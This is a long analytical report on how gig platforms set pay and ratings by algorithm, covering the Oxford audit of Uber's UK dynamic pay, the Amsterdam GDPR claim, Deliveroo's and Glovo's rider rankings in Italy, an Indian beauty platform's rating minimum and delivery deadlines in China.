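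The earliest recorded complaints about the formula date from the weeks after 20 January 2020, although shoppers in Seattle and New York may have complained earlier. Shipt's first recorded change came in July 2020, when it told shoppers in a post reviewed by Vice that it had fixed a technical issue that had lowered the estimated pay for some orders. Shipt also said in the post that it couldn't share the formula. The first outside confirmation of the complaints came on 15 October 2020, in a report by Coworker.org.

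## Uber's dynamic pay: drivers' suspicions tested on 1.5 million trips

The Shipt Calculator worked because shoppers could see the value of each order they delivered. Uber drivers in the UK lost access to the equivalent number, the passenger's fare, when the company changed its pay system in 2023. Many suspected that Uber was keeping more of the money, but they could no longer calculate its share.

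Reuben Binns, Jake Stein and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested the drivers' suspicions using the records of 258 drivers. Their audit, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, supports most of what the drivers said had happened to them, but offers much less support for their theories about why.

### From a fixed cut to a hidden one

When Uber started in the UK, fares depended on the distance and duration of the trip. Uber took a 20% cut of each fare, later raised to 25%. Drivers had little reason to object to higher fares, because they automatically got most of the increase.

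Uber announced dynamic pay in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the rest of the UK by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Both depend on the pick-up and drop-off points, the time of day and year, how likely either person is to cancel, and other factors that Uber hasn't disclosed. Under the old system, if the fare for a trip rose from £10 to £12, the driver's pay rose from £7.50 to £9. Now the driver might get £9, £7.50 or less.

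Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports. Some drivers started asking passengers what they had paid, and one learned that the passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber has since banned drivers from asking. In December 2024 or January 2025 (the audit gives both dates), it began showing drivers its average cut for the week, but not its cut on each trip.

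One driver who challenged Uber about a fare recalled being told that they had seen the price and accepted it by taking the trip. That's a fair answer to a complaint about one job, but a driver deciding whether to stay with Uber would also want to know what share of fares the company keeps.

### The dispute over waiting time

Drivers and Uber were already arguing about which hours count as work. Uber treated its UK drivers as independent contractors until 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that they were workers. The court also upheld an employment tribunal's view that their working time includes any time they are logged in and available for a request. Uber changed some of its terms, but it still pays drivers only for travelling to and carrying passengers.

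From 2020 to 2024, drivers in the audit averaged £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition but £15.98 on the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and vehicle costs. Waiting drivers cost Uber almost nothing, so it can recruit more of them and passengers get a car sooner, while the drivers bear the cost of the extra idle time. One driver thought passengers would credit Uber's AI for the quick pick-ups, when the reason was "a lot more drivers out there just sitting around".

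Uber's definition has some merit, because a waiting driver may have a competitor's app open and take a job from it. But if Uber paid for waiting, it would have a reason to keep waits short.

Some drivers suggested that Uber should advise them which hours to work. Binns and Stein's team go further and suggest that a transport service could offer set hours, since passenger demand is fairly predictable. But the slots can run out, as some of Glovo's couriers in Italy found.

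### What fifteen drivers suspected

A few months after dynamic pay arrived, one of the researchers and an organiser held a workshop with 15 drivers who wanted to learn from their work data. The drivers had several suspicions:

- Uber was taking more than the 25% it claimed, and had hidden the fares to conceal this.
- They were waiting longer between jobs because Uber had recruited too many drivers. One put the number of newcomers at 10,000.
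- The software sent less work to drivers who refused jobs. One driver described turning down two, wondering "Is the system trying to ignore me?", and deciding to take the next one whether it suited or not.
- They could no longer predict what a trip would pay.

One participant also expected drivers to split into two groups, with experienced ones turning down bad jobs and newcomers accepting them.

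Some of these suspicions predate dynamic pay. Swissinfo's *Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland* describes Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019. He sometimes worked 60 to 70 hours a week for less than €6 an hour, and couldn't understand why other drivers earned more. He says drivers who refused too many trips got fewer offers. He asked Uber for all the data it held on him, and says it refused or sent only part of it.

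### How the audit pooled the records

Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers in the Amsterdam dismissal cases, was founded by James Farrar, one of the lead claimants in the Supreme Court case. It collects drivers' data in bulk. Drivers authorise it in writing to make data access requests for them. Platforms resist, so it often has to complain to regulators or bring in lawyers.

Uber's reply for one driver typically contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of its systems. The researchers spent many days in Worker Info Exchange's office learning what the files meant, and wrote software for staff to clean and combine them. The software ran on a dedicated laptop there and removed names and other identifying details before the researchers received the data. The 258 files covered trips from 2016 to 2024.

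These records are better evidence than screenshots because they come directly from Uber's systems and include the passenger's fare, which drivers could no longer see. The records didn't link payments to particular trips, so the researchers matched the two by time. They then compared each payment with the fare, and checked with drivers and passengers that the fares were right.

The audit has no direct measure of Uber's cut in the last year of the old pay system. From February 2022, after Uber changed its payment arrangements in response to the Supreme Court ruling, the column that had held the fare contained something else. The real fares returned only with dynamic pay in February 2023. In earlier records, Uber's cut was always 20% or, from 2021, 25%.

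### Less pay, mostly because of longer waits

Binns, Stein and colleagues compared average hourly pay in the year before dynamic pay with the year after. They adjusted the figures for inflation but didn't subtract drivers' costs.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

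Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of logged-in time that Uber paid for. It fell from about 60% to 53%, so a driver logged in for 40 hours was paid for about 21 of them, down from 24. Longer waits account for roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay, and lower pay for the jobs accounts for the rest. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

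The drivers were right about the waiting, but the audit can't establish its cause. They thought Uber had recruited too many people, which could have happened without dynamic pay. Higher fares may also have put passengers off. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pay on earnings, waiting or predictability from changes in passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and how drivers reacted. The only change they attribute directly to dynamic pay is that Uber's cut now varies from trip to trip.

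The paper also tracks 114 drivers who worked throughout both years. After the change, 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned about the same before the change. A gap then opened between them, and it narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. Average hourly pay for the 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper describes this as a larger drop than the one for all drivers, but average pay for all drivers fell further, from £22.20 to £19.06. The most likely explanation is that the figures for the 114 aren't adjusted for inflation, in which case their real loss was larger than £1.45 an hour.

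Drivers who joined after the change earned more per hour than those who had joined earlier, which raised the overall average. They may have worked busier hours, or Uber may have given them better jobs. Because they were new, they were also the least likely to notice the change.

In the audit, 82% of the 114 drivers lost out, but the share is probably lower among all of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. Everyone in the audit had signed up with Worker Info Exchange, and the files date from October 2023 to December 2024, when drivers already knew how dynamic pay had affected them. Those whose pay had fallen had more reason to ask for their data. On the other hand, the 114 don't include anyone who quit in the first year because of low pay.

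The researchers argue that the drivers in their audit resemble the wider workforce in age and sex, and are only slightly younger. In the audit, 58% of drivers were under 40, which is close to the 52% in a 2019 study co-written by an Uber employee but far above the 32% among London's licensed private hire drivers. Even a perfect match on age would not make up for the way drivers joined the audit.

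### How a 25% average can hide a larger cut

UK media had reported Uber taking cuts as high as 47%. An Uber spokesman replied that such cuts were not typical over a week, and that the company's share had been stable for years. The Oxford figures partly support this, since Uber's mean cut was still 25%.

But the median cut was 29%. Uber often took 40–50% of a fare and sometimes more than half, while on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger paid. Only 46% of drivers still kept an average of 75% or more of the fare.

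The mean can stay at 25% while Uber keeps more money, because Uber takes larger cuts of higher fares. Here is an invented example with five trips:

| Passenger's fare | Uber's cut | Uber keeps | Driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | −20% | −£1.00 | £6.00 |
| £10 | 29% | £2.90 | £7.10 |
| £10 | 29% | £2.90 | £7.10 |
| £15 | 37% | £5.55 | £9.45 |
| £40 | 50% | £20.00 | £20.00 |
| **Total: £80** | **Mean: 25%** | **£30.35** | **£49.65** |

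The five percentages average exactly 25%, but Uber keeps £30.35 of the £80. At a flat 25% it would have kept £20, and the driver would have earned £10.35 more. The loss on the £5 trip lowers the average percentage a lot but reduces Uber's total by only £1.

To see whether this was happening in practice, the researchers calculated how much Uber kept from fares, after paying the driver, per hour the driver spent on trips. This amount rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. It isn't profit, because Uber also has to cover staff, software and other costs.

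The 38% increase probably overstates the effect of dynamic pay. Uber's cut was only 20% for the first year of the earlier period, so part of the increase came from the move to 25%. The paper also doesn't say whether it adjusted these amounts for inflation, as it did for hourly pay. The pattern across trips is stronger evidence. The higher the fare, the larger Uber's cut and the less the driver earned per minute, so drivers who favor expensive trips may be lowering their own earnings per minute.

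Uber uses a different method for the weekly figure it shows drivers, subtracting passenger discounts and outside charges, such as London's congestion charge, from its cut. If Uber discounts a £10 trip to £8 and pays the driver £7, the researchers would put Uber's cut at £3, while Uber would put it at £1. The researchers argue that the full price is what Uber thinks the trip is worth, but Uber's method also makes sense, since it receives only £8. A driver reading the weekly figure would also need to know whether Uber averages the percentages, as in the example, or divides the total it kept by the total fares, which would give 38% for the five invented trips.

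### Refused jobs and unpredictable pay

The suspicion that Uber punishes drivers for refusing jobs remains unproven. Drivers whose hourly pay held up or rose tended to accept a slightly larger share of the jobs offered to them. Uber holding back work from drivers who refused it could explain this, but so could the fact that drivers who accept more jobs spend less time waiting, which raises their hourly pay. Settling the question would require data on the jobs Uber offered to other drivers nearby, which a driver's own file doesn't include.

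The evidence was weaker for the idea that experience would protect drivers. Those who gained and those who lost had similar years of experience and worked similar hours.

To test whether pay had become less predictable, Binns, Stein and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips to predict pay in another. The models used more than 60 facts about each trip, including distance, duration and time of day. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means predictions worse than that. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. The researchers conclude that what drivers had learned about pay over the years may no longer help them.

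Other results in the same paper make this hard to accept. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 for 2024. If dynamic pay had erased the old patterns, these models should have failed too. Trips from 2023 also predicted pay on other 2023 trips (0.86) about as well as 2022 trips predicted 2022 pay. A score of −54 could come from a change in how Uber recorded something in 2022, when the fare column also changed.

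Drivers may well have found their pay harder to predict, since they don't have pooled records and 60 variables. A model trained on 2023 data predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers could perhaps relearn the patterns over time. But the suspicion that pay became harder to predict has the weakest support of those the audit tested directly.

### Different pay for similar work

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the US legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using formulas that draw on detailed data about them and about demand. The term applies even if the company doesn't treat people differently because of race or sex. Dubal compares work paid this way to gambling, because workers keep taking jobs without knowing how the company will set their pay.

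The Oxford results fit part of this description, because drivers with similar pay, hours and experience ended up earning different amounts. But the audit didn't test whether Uber would offer two drivers different pay for the same trip, which is what many people would call personalised pay. Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. That could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, or offering less to drivers who usually accept less.

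In *Data Laws at Work*, Dubal (2025) also doubts that access to data will protect workers. Drivers won information about pay and dismissals in the cases that Worker Info Exchange supported against Uber and Ola, but Dubal argues that they couldn't use it to reduce the harm in any systematic way. Low-paid workers rarely have the money or technical knowledge to check whether a company is obeying data law. Even if they find out how the software sets their pay, employment law may not forbid it. Dubal therefore wants the law to prohibit harmful practices instead of mainly requiring companies to disclose them.

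Drivers got no more of the money after learning that Uber kept a larger share of expensive fares, which gives this argument some support. But information can lead to the kind of rules Dubal wants, and Dubal accepts that the released data may help drivers prove in court that platforms are their employers.

Eighteen US states have privacy laws modelled on the GDPR, but all except California's expressly exclude workers, so most American drivers can't demand their records as British drivers can. Researchers worked with a drivers' union in Colorado to build FairFare, a tool that estimates how much of each fare the platforms keep. Over 18 months, 45 drivers donated records of more than 76,000 trips. Organisers said the tool helped them influence Colorado Senate Bill 24-75, which requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. Forty-five volunteers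 can't represent all the state's drivers, but to support the bill, organisers needed only a convincing case that drivers lacked basic information.

### The claim in Amsterdam

Worker Info Exchange then used the data to seek compensation. Its sister foundation in Amsterdam, WIE International, sent Uber a formal letter in November 2025 demanding that it stop using dynamic pay. In *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asked its member unions to help collect more data across Europe. It also said that Uber's commission "often exceeds 50% of fares", a stronger claim than the Oxford finding that this happened on some trips.

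WIE International filed a collective claim at the Amsterdam District Court on 2 September 2026, according to La Nación's *Conductores de Uber de Europa llevan ante la justicia el sistema*. The official summary of the claim, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, covers everyone who has completed at least one Uber trip as a driver since 1 December 2020 in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland or Romania. It makes three allegations:

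- Uber's software sets pay and assigns trips without meaningful human involvement, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.
- Uber trained its software on drivers' personal data without a legal basis and without telling them enough about it.
- Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards from August 2021 to November 2023.

The foundation wants Uber to stop the first two practices, destroy the data it used for its dynamic models, and pay compensation for lost income, stress and uncertainty.

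The Article 22 argument will probably be the hardest to win. Uber could argue that the price of a single trip, which the driver is free to refuse, isn't serious enough for the rule to apply. The foundation answers that these decisions directly determine which trips drivers can get and how much they can earn. Uber could also say that its contracts with drivers require automated decisions. Italy's data protection authority accepted that argument in Foodinho's case but did not clear the company.

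Even a clear win on Article 22 would not set a minimum rate. Uber could add human review, or return to a published formula that paid drivers less. The claim for compensation therefore depends heavily on showing that dynamic pay reduced drivers' earnings.

WIE International commissioned the consultancy Oxera, which used data from drivers' access requests to make preliminary estimates of their hourly losses. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports the figures.

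| | UK | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the data who lost income | 66.7% | 48% |
| Their average loss per year | £5,337 | €7,508 |
| Their average loss per hour, in real terms | £3.44 | €7.15 |

The averages, including the £5,300 a year for UK drivers, cover only drivers who lost income. If the other third of UK drivers had neither gained nor lost, the average loss across the whole UK group would be about £3,560, and any gains would reduce it further. In the Dutch data, just over half of the drivers didn't lose income. The UK hourly and annual figures are consistent, since losing £3.44 an hour comes to about £5,300 a year for someone working 30 hours a week.

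Oxera's estimate and the Oxford audit also measure different changes. Oxera counts UK losses from 2021, two years before the audit's starting point. According to the foundation's recruitment page, Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, the harm goes back to 2020, when Uber began fixing prices before each trip, and Uber made its UK commission variable in 2022. The audit dates the variable commission to early 2023. A court would have to decide which of these changes caused the loss, and what drivers would have earned without them.

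Uber "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

The claimants have financial interests too. Innsworth Capital is paying for the case and will receive a success fee if drivers win. If Uber doesn't have to cover the fee, it will come out of drivers' compensation, capped at 25%, or 22.5% for union members. Drivers pay nothing if the case fails. The recruitment page is open to drivers from about 30 countries, although the claim covers only seven.

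WIE International must also persuade the court that it represents the drivers. Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026) describes a Dutch privacy case against Oracle and Salesforce in which the Supreme Court found that an appeal court had set this requirement too low. The number of drivers who sign up could therefore matter. TaxiPoint reports that another group, DRA, has been gathering UK drivers for its own possible action over dynamic pay and blocked accounts. The Amsterdam court has not yet ruled on WIE International's claim.

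### The three dates

The drivers' complaints in the Oxford workshop date from 2023, a few months after the change, though they had probably complained to one another sooner. The first outside confirmation came in June 2025, when the Oxford team presented the audit at a conference in Athens.

Uber's only recorded change came before that, in December 2024 or January 2025, when it began showing drivers its average weekly cut. It still doesn't show them its cut on each trip.

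## Opaque ratings on Upwork, in Italy and in India

Uber drivers could at least see their pay fall, whereas a low rating often costs workers jobs that they never hear about.

Ratings can cut a worker's income in several ways. On freelance sites such as Upwork, a worker's score affects how high they appear in clients' search results. On two Italian delivery apps, a courier's score determined how early they could book shifts, and those who booked later chose from the shifts that were left. Some platforms also set a minimum rating and close the accounts of people below it, as Uber did to some drivers in Europe.

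To respond sensibly, a worker needs to know which score matters, how the platform calculates it and how high it has to be. One freelance platform hid its formula, the delivery company Glovo kept a rating that couriers couldn't see, and an Indian beauty platform suddenly raised its minimum score. Deliveroo riders in Italy knew roughly what counted towards their score, but the company ignored their reasons for missing a shift.

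### A score that freelancers couldn't work out

In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied how freelancers on a large online platform coped with a secret rating formula. The research took more than three years and combined interviews, archives and Rahman's observations as a registered user. Rahman doesn't name the platform, so it may not be Upwork.

The platform's first rating was fairly easy to understand. It averaged the scores clients gave each project, with more weight on expensive projects. But nearly everyone had close to five stars, so clients couldn't use the rating to choose between freelancers. Freelancers sometimes helped inflate such ratings. Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their “Digital Boss”* (2022) describes how some on FindWork, the site in Cameron and Rahman's study, demanded five stars before they would start a project. Others offered discounts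 for a high rating, or asked a friendly client to split one project into several contracts and rate each one. A platform therefore has a reasonable motive to change its formula and keep the new one secret.

After the change, far fewer freelancers had top scores. A freelancer's score might rise, fall or stay the same when a project ended. Some whose scores fell couldn't find anything that had gone wrong, and the platform offered no way to appeal. In Marxist Sociology's *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), Rahman quotes a top-rated freelancer who compared the score to a class grade with unknown criteria and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?"

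Freelancers tried to work out the formula but could rarely confirm their theories, because the formula had changed or other people's scores behaved differently. An Uber driver who chased a surge soon found out whether the trip had been worth it, but a freelancer might finish a whole project and still not know which part of it had moved the score. Rahman's earlier dissertation, *Invisible cages* (2019), called the result "superstitious reactivity", meaning that people changed their behaviour without ever learning whether it helped. Experience didn't help much, and the most successful freelancers were as puzzled as the rest.

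Some freelancers experimented to raise their scores, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their choice depended partly on how much they needed the income and whether their score had fallen. According to *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, highly rated freelancers who relied on the platform tended to experiment after their score dropped. If it hadn't dropped, they tended to limit their activity to protect it.

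Some also tried to persuade clients to hire and pay them outside the platform, which could get their accounts suspended. The platform earned nothing from such deals. According to Rahman's summary, these workers depended on the platform and had seen their scores fall.

Under Upwork's current system, a freelancer's Job Success Score can drop for no visible reason. Upwork publishes the main factors in the score, including client feedback, the reasons contracts ended, the value of projects and long-term client relationships, but not the full formula. Upwork considers a score of 90% or more excellent and warns that freelancers below 79% may struggle to win new projects.

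Clients on Upwork leave both public and private feedback. Freelancers can see the public ratings and comments. In private, clients give a reason for ending the contract and rate how likely they are to recommend the freelancer, on a scale of 0 to 10. A client could give five stars in public and a 3 in private, and the freelancer would see only the stars. Clients may be more honest in private because they don't expect an argument. In its *Job Success Score Update* (2023), Upwork gave public feedback more weight and said this would make it easier for freelancers to connect their score with their results.

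### Deliveroo's three booking times

Deliveroo's riders in Italy had more information about their ranking. The Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* of 31 December 2020, a ruling on a lawsuit by three trade unions, describes how it worked:

1. The software calculated two figures for each rider from 14 days of work. The first, reliability, fell if the rider booked a shift and didn't log in within its first 15 minutes. The second measured how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday.
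2. At 11 a.m. every Monday, the 15% of riders with the best figures could start booking shifts for the following week.
3. The next 25% could start at 3 p.m.
4. Everyone else had to wait until 5 p.m.

A rider who had been in all three groups testified that riders in the first could book up to 40 hours a week, those in the second 13 to 17, and those in the third one or two if they were lucky. The rider had dropped from the second group to the third after cancelling weekend shifts late, which cut their reliability from 86% to 81%. The hours are one person's estimates, but Deliveroo's witness agreed that riders in the first group had more shifts to choose from.

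The unions sued on 16 December 2019, arguing that the ranking punished riders for going on strike. Social Europe describes how informal groups such as Riders Union Bologna gathered riders' complaints and experiences, while the traditional unions used their established position to go to court. A union official testified that riders were reluctant to strike because it would cost them future shifts as well as that day's pay. Riders had said the same about falling ill.

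Deliveroo answered that riders never had to book a shift, because they could log in whenever there was room. It said they could also cancel a booking at any time before the shift began without harming their figures, and that riders who wanted to stop work during a shift could log in and refuse every order.

The judge didn't accept any of this. Riders could log in only from inside the delivery zone, so a striker would have had to turn up for work and a sick rider to leave home. Cancelling well in advance would have let Deliveroo find replacements, defeating the purpose of a strike. The rider who testified had never found a free slot to log in to without a booking.

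One of the few facts in dispute was whether late cancellations affected riders' figures. Deliveroo's website told riders that if they cancelled less than 24 hours ahead, that day would count among the 14 days used to calculate their figures, which might fall as a result. The company's witness first said that late cancellations made no difference, then accepted that they could lower a rider's figure for weekend evenings. Deliveroo never explained the calculation to the court, and the judge held this against the company because only Deliveroo could have explained it.

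The central question was whether the ranking amounted to indirect discrimination, which Pa Edrissa Manjang also alleged against Uber Eats. Italian law protects union activity as a form of personal belief, and since 2019 it has also protected self-employed couriers from discrimination. Once the unions presented facts suggesting discrimination, Deliveroo had to disprove it or justify the rule.

The ranking penalised a rider who skipped a shift on a whim as much as one who was on strike, ill or looking after a sick child. Deliveroo argued that this was neutral, since the platform neither knew nor wanted to know why riders missed shifts. The judge objected to ignoring riders' reasons, because the law protects some of those reasons.

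Deliveroo's witness also weakened the company's argument by testifying that staff corrected a rider's figures in two situations, when an accident had stopped the rider from working consecutive shifts and when the site had crashed. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could take reasons into account but had chosen to ignore all the others.

The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000, publish the decision on its website and publish an extract in a national newspaper. It couldn't order the company to stop using the ranking because Deliveroo had dropped it two months earlier. The case was a summary proceeding, and the unions didn't have to name a rider who had lost shifts by striking. The ruling therefore establishes that the rules disadvantaged strikers, but not how many lost work. The unions also alleged that Deliveroo introduced the ranking around the time of the first riders' strikes,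 in 2017 and 2018, but the judge made no finding on that.

IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) attributes the discrimination to "Frank", a Deliveroo algorithm. Deliveroo told the court that Frank assigned orders and was unrelated to riders' figures, and the ruling concerns only the booking system.

### Glovo's second rating

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, was already examining both delivery companies when the unions sued Deliveroo. It inspected Deliveroo's offices on 19 and 20 June 2019 and turned to Foodinho, which runs Glovo in Italy, in July. It fined Foodinho €2.6 million on 10 June 2021 and Deliveroo €2.5 million on 22 July.

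According to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021), the Foodinho decision was the Italian data protection authority's first about riders. It required Foodinho to check that its algorithms for booking shifts and assigning orders didn't discriminate. Foodinho appealed, and the dispute was still in court in December 2023.

Like Deliveroo, Glovo let couriers with better scores book shifts first. Marco, a courier in the small town of Rieti who didn't want to use his real name, started in 2020 and climbed the ranking. He told BusinessLIVE (*‘Digital wild west’ pits low-paid gig workers against one another*, 2022) that there was enough work for everyone until more riders joined in 2021. A ranking matters little while shifts are plentiful, so couriers may not notice its effects until long after the company introduces it.

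The same article lists length of service among the factors in the ranking. Inspectors later found that the part of Glovo's score labelled "seniority" actually measured recent deliveries, so a courier with years at Glovo would have had no advantage over a newcomer with the same recent orders.

Couriers could in principle have found this out by comparing their scores, but they couldn't have found a rating that the app never displayed. Claudio Agosti, Gaetano Priori and others analysed the couriers' app between 2021 and 2023 for the European Trade Union Institute's report *Exercising workers' rights in algorithmic management systems* (2023). They posed as a courier and ran the app on a modified version of Android that let them see what it was doing in the background. Among the data linked to the courier's profile, they found a rating that didn't match the excellence score or appear in the app's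 documentation.

The researchers suspected that Glovo was secretly grading its couriers. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo*, an article on their findings, suggests the company might be basing important decisions on the hidden score. Glovo declined to comment. The researchers sent their findings to the data protection authority. The authority received a report about the app, probably theirs, on 7 July 2023 and sent inspectors later that month.

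Foodinho's explanations changed during the two-day inspection. The company first said it didn't know what the rating meant, then that it was part of the excellence score. Inspectors opened the database and found a table of ratings calculated from customers' feedback. The table included couriers in Italy. Foodinho then said that Glovo used these ratings only in other countries, and that the rating sent to the app, fixed at 4.5 for every courier, was left over from an older version.

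The researchers were right that Glovo kept a rating it hadn't disclosed, but the inspection gives little support to the claim that the rating affected couriers' work, because a company can't rank people by a number that is the same for all of them. The ratings in the database did differ between couriers, but the only evidence that Foodinho didn't use them in Italy is the company's own statement. The study's findings on location tracking and data sharing had more effect, and EDRi credits the study with uncovering both.

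The company's word isn't entirely reliable either. Glovo's system listed "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments" as possible reasons for blocking a courier. In March 2023, Foodinho said that it used neither in Italy and had asked its parent company to switch them off. Its operators' records contradicted it on reassignments, so its denial about bad ratings needs independent evidence.

In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million. Centro Diritti Umani's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches* reports that more than 35,000 riders were affected. According to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024), the authority also ordered the company to prevent discriminatory uses of ratings based on customer feedback, which can reflect customers' prejudices. The authority had given a similar order in 2021,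 but Glovo had continued to use customer feedback in couriers' scores.

### When 4.6 stopped being enough

In India, workers could see their rating, but the minimum changed. The online publication Bot Populi tells the story of Sheetal, a 42-year-old beautician in Mumbai who joined a large platform for at-home beauty services. The account, written by a researcher who accompanied Sheetal on jobs, uses pseudonyms for the workers and the platform, which it calls Beauticare.

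Sheetal paid 52,000 rupees for the compulsory training and a kit of products, with savings she had kept secret from an abusive husband. About a year and a half later, the app warned her that her average rating of 4.6 was below the new minimum of 4.75, and that she would lose her job if she didn't improve it quickly. Two weeks later she woke up to find her account blocked, and she had no way to file a complaint.

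The previous minimum was 4.5. Workers who fell below it used to get a warning, three chances to retrain and 20 jobs in which to recover. The researcher estimates that the change affected hundreds, possibly thousands, of women across the country. Many went to the platform's offices to ask for an explanation, and managers told them that they had no control over the decision.

The platform calculated the rating as a simple average of a worker's last 100 ratings, which most workers didn't know. At 4.6, Sheetal's last 100 ratings added up to 460 stars, and she needed 475. Each new rating replaced the oldest one, so if the old ratings averaged 4.6, each new five-star rating would have added only 0.4 of a star to the total. She would have needed 38 five-star ratings in a row, or nearly three a day for two weeks. Even five-star ratings on all 20 jobs allowed under the old rules would have brought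 her only to 4.68.

Many workers came to believe that the platform was secretly lowering their five-star ratings to stop their averages from rising. The formula could give the same impression without any cheating. If 60 of a worker's last 100 ratings were fives and 40 were fours, the average would be 4.6, and most new fives would replace old fives and leave it unchanged. The researcher doesn't report comparing the app's figures with the ratings customers entered, so manipulation remains possible, though everything in the account could be explained without it.

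The researcher interviewed managers to find out why the minimum had changed. The platform had found that workers' average ratings closely tracked its Net Promoter Score, a common measure of customer loyalty, and used a model based on this link to set the minimum. The change came as the company was pushing for faster growth.

The platform had a plausible business reason, since customers who are disappointed with a beautician may not come back. But the managers' claim that the machine had decided was misleading. The model could estimate which rating went with which level of customer loyalty, but people had to choose the level they wanted and give workers two weeks to reach the matching rating. The minimum also applied to workers who had already bought the training and the kit under easier rules.

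### What workers could find out

| | What workers could see | What they couldn't see | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman's freelance platform | Scores fell without an obvious cause | The formula | It didn't |
| Deliveroo, Italy | Missed shifts and late cancellations led to later booking times | That staff corrected figures after accidents and crashes | Testimony in court |
| Glovo, Italy | Their score and their booking time | The weight of each factor and the second rating | Inspections and the study of the app |
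| Beauty platform, India | The minimum had risen | Why it had risen and, for most, how the average worked | A researcher's interviews with managers |

Workers understood ratings best when they had a visible effect at a fixed time. Deliveroo riders could compare their figures and booking times every Monday, and Deliveroo's witness confirmed much of what they said. Glovo couriers had also worked out a good deal. In June 2023 a court in Palermo ordered Glovo to disclose how its algorithm assigned work. Fabio Pace, an official of the union involved, says in Valmassoi's *Accessing the algorithm to build union power* that the union already knew most of this information but needed it disclosed.

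Wang (2026) points out in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* that an empty calendar could mean the platform has moved a freelancer down the search results, but it could also mean that demand has fallen, clients want something else or the freelancer has changed their profile. Telling these apart would require dated records of the freelancer's ranking and of the jobs available at the time, which only the platform is likely to have.

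Technical studies can show that a company stores a score, but usually not how it uses the score, because the decisions happen on the company's own servers. In Glovo's case, finding out more took inspectors with access to the database.

### The three dates

In the Deliveroo case, the earliest dated complaint about the ranking is the unions' lawsuit of 16 December 2019, although riders had raised the problem with union officials before then. Deliveroo made its first change on 2 November 2020, 25 days before the final hearing, when it stopped using riders' figures to decide when they could book. The company still denied that the ranking had discriminated against anyone. The Bologna court was the first outside body to confirm the complaint, on 31 December 2020.

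## Delivery times in China: when workers' coping hides the danger

A freelancer whose score has dropped can point to it when complaining. But many food delivery riders in China kept their numbers good by running red lights, so the companies' records showed little sign of a problem.

Much of what outsiders know about delivery times in China comes from Lai Youxuan's article *外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System"), published in the Chinese magazine *Renwu* on 8 September 2020. It draws on nearly six months of interviews with about 30 riders, whose names the magazine changed, and with station managers, police and researchers. Chuang (2020), a website about labour in China, published an English translation. The riders aren't a random sample, and the algorithm teams at the two main platforms, Meituan and Ele.me (now Taobao Flash Sale), refused to discuss their systems.

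### What the time limit had to cover

When a customer orders, the software picks a rider and calculates a deadline, often 30 to 60 minutes away, according to *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (Chen and colleagues, 2022). In that time the rider has to reach the restaurant, wait for the food, ride to the customer and perhaps queue for a lift. At busy times, riders interviewed for the study carried eight or nine orders at once, so one delay could make several late.

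Meituan said its estimates included time spent in lifts, but one of its algorithm specialists admitted that restaurants' cooking times were hard to work out, even from past orders. One rider in Lai's article waited 40 minutes for a soup that the restaurant hadn't started making when the rider arrived. Riders could make up such delays only on the road.

The penalty for lateness depended on the type of rider. Full-time riders worked through local delivery stations and couldn't refuse orders. A Meituan rider in Hunan said that riders lost 0.1 yuan on every order if their on-time rate fell below 98%, and 0.2 yuan if it fell below 97%. Crowdsourced riders chose their own hours but lost half the fee if an order was even one second late.

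Bonuses added to the pressure. One crowdsourced Meituan rider described a bonus of 220 yuan for completing 200 orders in a week with 97% on time, so a seventh late order would mean losing it. Meituan also gave riders ranks from bronze to king, much like the work games Burawoy saw in a factory. Stations received less per order if more than 3% of their orders were late, which also cut their managers' pay.

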